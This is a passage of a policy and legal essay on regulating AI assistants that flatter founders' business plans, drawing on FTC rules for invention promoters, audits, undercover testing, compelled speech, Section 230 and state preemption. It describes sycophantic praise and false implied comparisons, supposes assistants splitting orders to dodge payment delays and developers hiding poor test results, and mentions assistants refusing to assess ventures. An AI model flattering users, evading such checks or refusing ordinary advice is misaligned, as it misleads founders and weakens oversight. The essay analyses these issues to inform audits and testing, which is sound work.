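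Even an accurate figure might not help users much, since the coin-jar experiments found that disclosing a motive can make advice worse. Removing the conflict or its effect, as in the SEC's withdrawn proposal, would be a stronger remedy where a developer earns a lot from commissions.

The ban on implied selection needs little change to cover assistants. An assistant that tells a founder their idea is in the top 5% implies that it has compared the idea with many others, and normally it has not. Anyone can test for such claims by submitting mediocre plans and reading the replies. A developer might train its model to write "unusually strong" instead, so testers should look for the implied comparison rather than particular phrases. Because a model's wording varies, regulators could set a maximum rate of violations instead of punishing every one.

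Net-profit statements also work well in advertising. When an advertisement features a founder who built a business with the developer's assistant, the developer can ask whether the business has covered its costs and print the answer. If the founder has only just launched, the advertisement should say that the business has made no profit yet.

Success stories in an assistant's replies need a different remedy. A developer can't check the accounts of every company its model mentions, but it can train the model to include failures or the base rate of success.

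### Earnings claims and waiting periods

A developer that advertises "our users earn $5,000 a month" should need the same proof as a business opportunity seller, including the percentage of users who earn that much. Requiring written proof for every forecast in an assistant's reply would be unreasonable, because users ask for forecasts and the developer isn't selling the venture.

The assistant could instead show where each number came from. If a founder expects 200 customers a day at $9 each, the assistant is only doing arithmetic when it projects annual sales of $657,000. If the assistant supplied the 200, it should give a source or call the number a guess. The assistant could evade this requirement by encouraging the founder to suggest an optimistic number first. Testers could check for this by comparing its forecasts with industry figures.

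Waiting periods have little use in ordinary conversations, because an assistant usually takes no money for the venture and may have no information that a user is about to sign a lease. They become more useful if the assistant can order stock or register a business. The company that handles the payment could delay large purchases the assistant suggested, although the assistant might split one order into several to keep each below the size that triggers a delay. The Business Opportunity Rule's seven-day wait could apply unchanged to a startup adviser's $2,000 launch package.

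### Records and undercover tests

Davison had to keep its sales scripts. An AI developer could instead keep its system prompts, grading criteria, A/B test results and warnings from staff. Dated copies would show whether the developer knew that a new version of its assistant approved too many weak plans. Keeping retired models available would also let auditors check complaints about past advice. The developer could do all this without storing more of its users' conversations.

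A record-keeping rule needs to be paired with a duty to test, because a company could keep embarrassing results out of its records by never running the tests that would produce them. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among those it used to decide on the April 2025 release, so a record-keeping rule alone would have preserved the favourable results and a few staff messages.

Undercover testing is easier with assistants than with promoters. The FTC's investigator had to invent a name and a product and talk to a salesman. A researcher can submit 1,000 plans to an assistant in a day, change only the founder's tone, and repeat the test after every update. A developer might forbid this in its terms of service or treat suspected testers differently, so researchers would need legal protection and ordinary-looking accounts. Some accounts should have a history, because the Meta researchers found that adding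 a short user profile made models wrongly agree with users more often.

### Where the comparison fails

A developer typically charges no fee for each idea, so the best reason to distrust a promoter's praise doesn't apply to an assistant's. The assistant's praise may still be unreliable because of how the developer trained the model.

There is also no proof that any developer intended to make founders overspend. Lack of intent would not be a defence under Section 5, but a firm's conduct affects which remedy a court chooses, as it did in Davison's case. A developer that measures sycophancy and tries to reduce it gives regulators less reason to dictate its assistant's wording.

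Encouragement can also be useful. It may lead someone to build a $50 prototype and learn from it, whereas Davison's praise led mostly to fees. Many users also seem to discount flattery, at least in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. An audit would show whether an assistant's praise varies enough with the quality of the plan for users to discount it.

Some promoter rules would take more effort to apply to assistants than they were worth. Calculating a true success rate would mean following the finances of millions of people, including many who asked about an idea once and forgot it. Judging by Davison's later client numbers, published figures also have a limited effect on customers. Few founders would study an audit result before asking an assistant about opening a café. Journalists, business advisers and the developer's own staff might use the result more, especially if it affected which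 version of a model the company released.

### The case for new rules and the case against

Supporters can argue that the market won't correct this problem because founders get slow, unclear feedback on the advice they follow. A developer can test its model in a day but has little reason to publish a poor result. The attorneys general asked AI companies for transparent third-party audits for sycophancy, according to APH Networks' *State attorneys general warn Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and other AI giants*.

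A slight bias could also cost users a lot in total, even if no individual founder loses an unusual amount. In a hypothetical case where a million founders consult an assistant, and flattery persuades 2% of them to put $5,000 each into ventures they would otherwise have dropped, those founders would spend an extra $100 million.

Opponents can reply that no trial has linked an assistant's praise to bad ventures, and that ordinary assistants can improve people's decisions. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, calls the FTC's draft a "policy proposal in search of a problem" because it identifies no deceived consumer. New duties would burden small developers most. Large ones might make their assistants refuse to assess ventures, which would send founders back to friends and paid coaches, who may also flatter them.

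The lack of evidence is a good reason not to restrict what assistants may tell founders. It is a weaker reason to oppose audits, because audits would provide some of the missing evidence without requiring any change to assistants' replies.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech, including any that would make developers publish audit results. The main precedent in favour of such a requirement is *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing information. The lawyer's claim resembles Davison's offer to "work for free".

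Sayyed notes that disclosures under *Zauderer* must be purely factual and uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s more lenient standard to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. It refused because the notice was about a contested subject and about services that the state, not the centres, provided.

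A required notice such as "In a test of 1,000 plans, this assistant approved 900, of which 68 had succeeded" makes a checkable claim about the developer's own product. It has a reasonable chance of meeting the *Zauderer* standard if it defines success and explains where the plans came from. "This assistant flatters its users" would be much harder to defend, because a developer could dispute the description. A notice on the subscription page would also be safer than one in every reply, since it would accompany a sale rather than interrupt what may be protected expression.

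EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the FTC's draft would let the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would worsen the violation. An audit rule would raise less of this concern if independent researchers chose the test plans and developers faced no penalty for a low score.

A ban on praising weak plans would face a much greater constitutional obstacle. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), a case about talk therapy, the Supreme Court gave strong protection to professional advice. Sayyed reads the decision as making viewpoint-based rules presumptively unconstitutional even when a licensed professional is advising one person. Fraud remains an exception, so this protection would not cover a company that made up a review team.

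The Court has not decided whether a model's replies are the developer's own protected speech. Fentonmiller believes precedent fully protects them and cites a decision on video games. Sayyed thinks the answer may depend on the application.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects websites from many claims over their users' posts. Whether it also protects an AI company depends largely on who provides the information in a model's reply.

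Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it would not protect a company whose chatbot is the speaker. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues for wider protection. It cites a 2024 ruling that the social network X did not lose its immunity by using AI to moderate content. But moderating other people's posts is quite different from writing a new opinion of a business plan.

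The 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* is more relevant. A federal court in California accepted that advertising text from Meta's AI tool could plausibly be Meta's own creation, a conclusion the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter call unprecedented. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not establish that Meta was liable.

As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025), and neither side has been eager to test the question. OpenAI chose not to raise the defence in *Walters*, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that it had no reason to risk an unfavourable ruling when it could win in other ways. Plaintiffs have often sued over defective products instead of harmful speech.

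The Section 230 defence may also be less valuable than it was. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the section protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Masnick and Beadon criticise the ruling in *Section 230 stories* because the section's main benefit was to end weak lawsuits early. A law that required audit results would probably avoid the dispute, since it would regulate what developers say about their own products rather than hold developers liable for someone else's information.

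### Federal policy on state AI laws

States have regulated invention promoters more strictly than Congress has, and they might do the same with assistants. But the Trump administration is trying to limit state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when states require changes to AI outputs. The FTC responded with its July draft, which describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it, to the extent the two conflict.

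Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has no authority to override state laws and has not shown that obeying them deceives anyone. Sayyed also rejects the FTC's claim of a conflict, because a company could obey the state law and tell users how it had changed its system.

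A state law that only required developers to publish audits would be hard to challenge on the FTC's theory, because it would not change a model's replies. A law that required assistants to mention failure rates would be easier to challenge. Colorado, the FTC's main example, replaced its 2024 Act in May 2026 with a law based on notices, before the courts had decided the issue. EPIC said the new law removed many important testing requirements.

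Congress could create a bigger obstacle to state audit requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. It would leave in place general consumer protection law and state rules for companies that deploy AI, so a state might be unable to make OpenAI audit ChatGPT's business advice but still able to regulate a company that sells a startup adviser built on OpenAI's model. In November 2026 Trahan called for a version that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill. That version might allow a state audit requirement.

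The FTC could collect evidence before any new law is passed. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to provide information, and it is already using that power to study chatbots. *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the findings will also inform the agency's enforcement. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use the same power to find out what AI companies claim, what consumers expect and whether hidden steering occurs. In a similar order on business advice, the FTC could ask developers how often successive versions of their models approved the same weak plans in internal tests.
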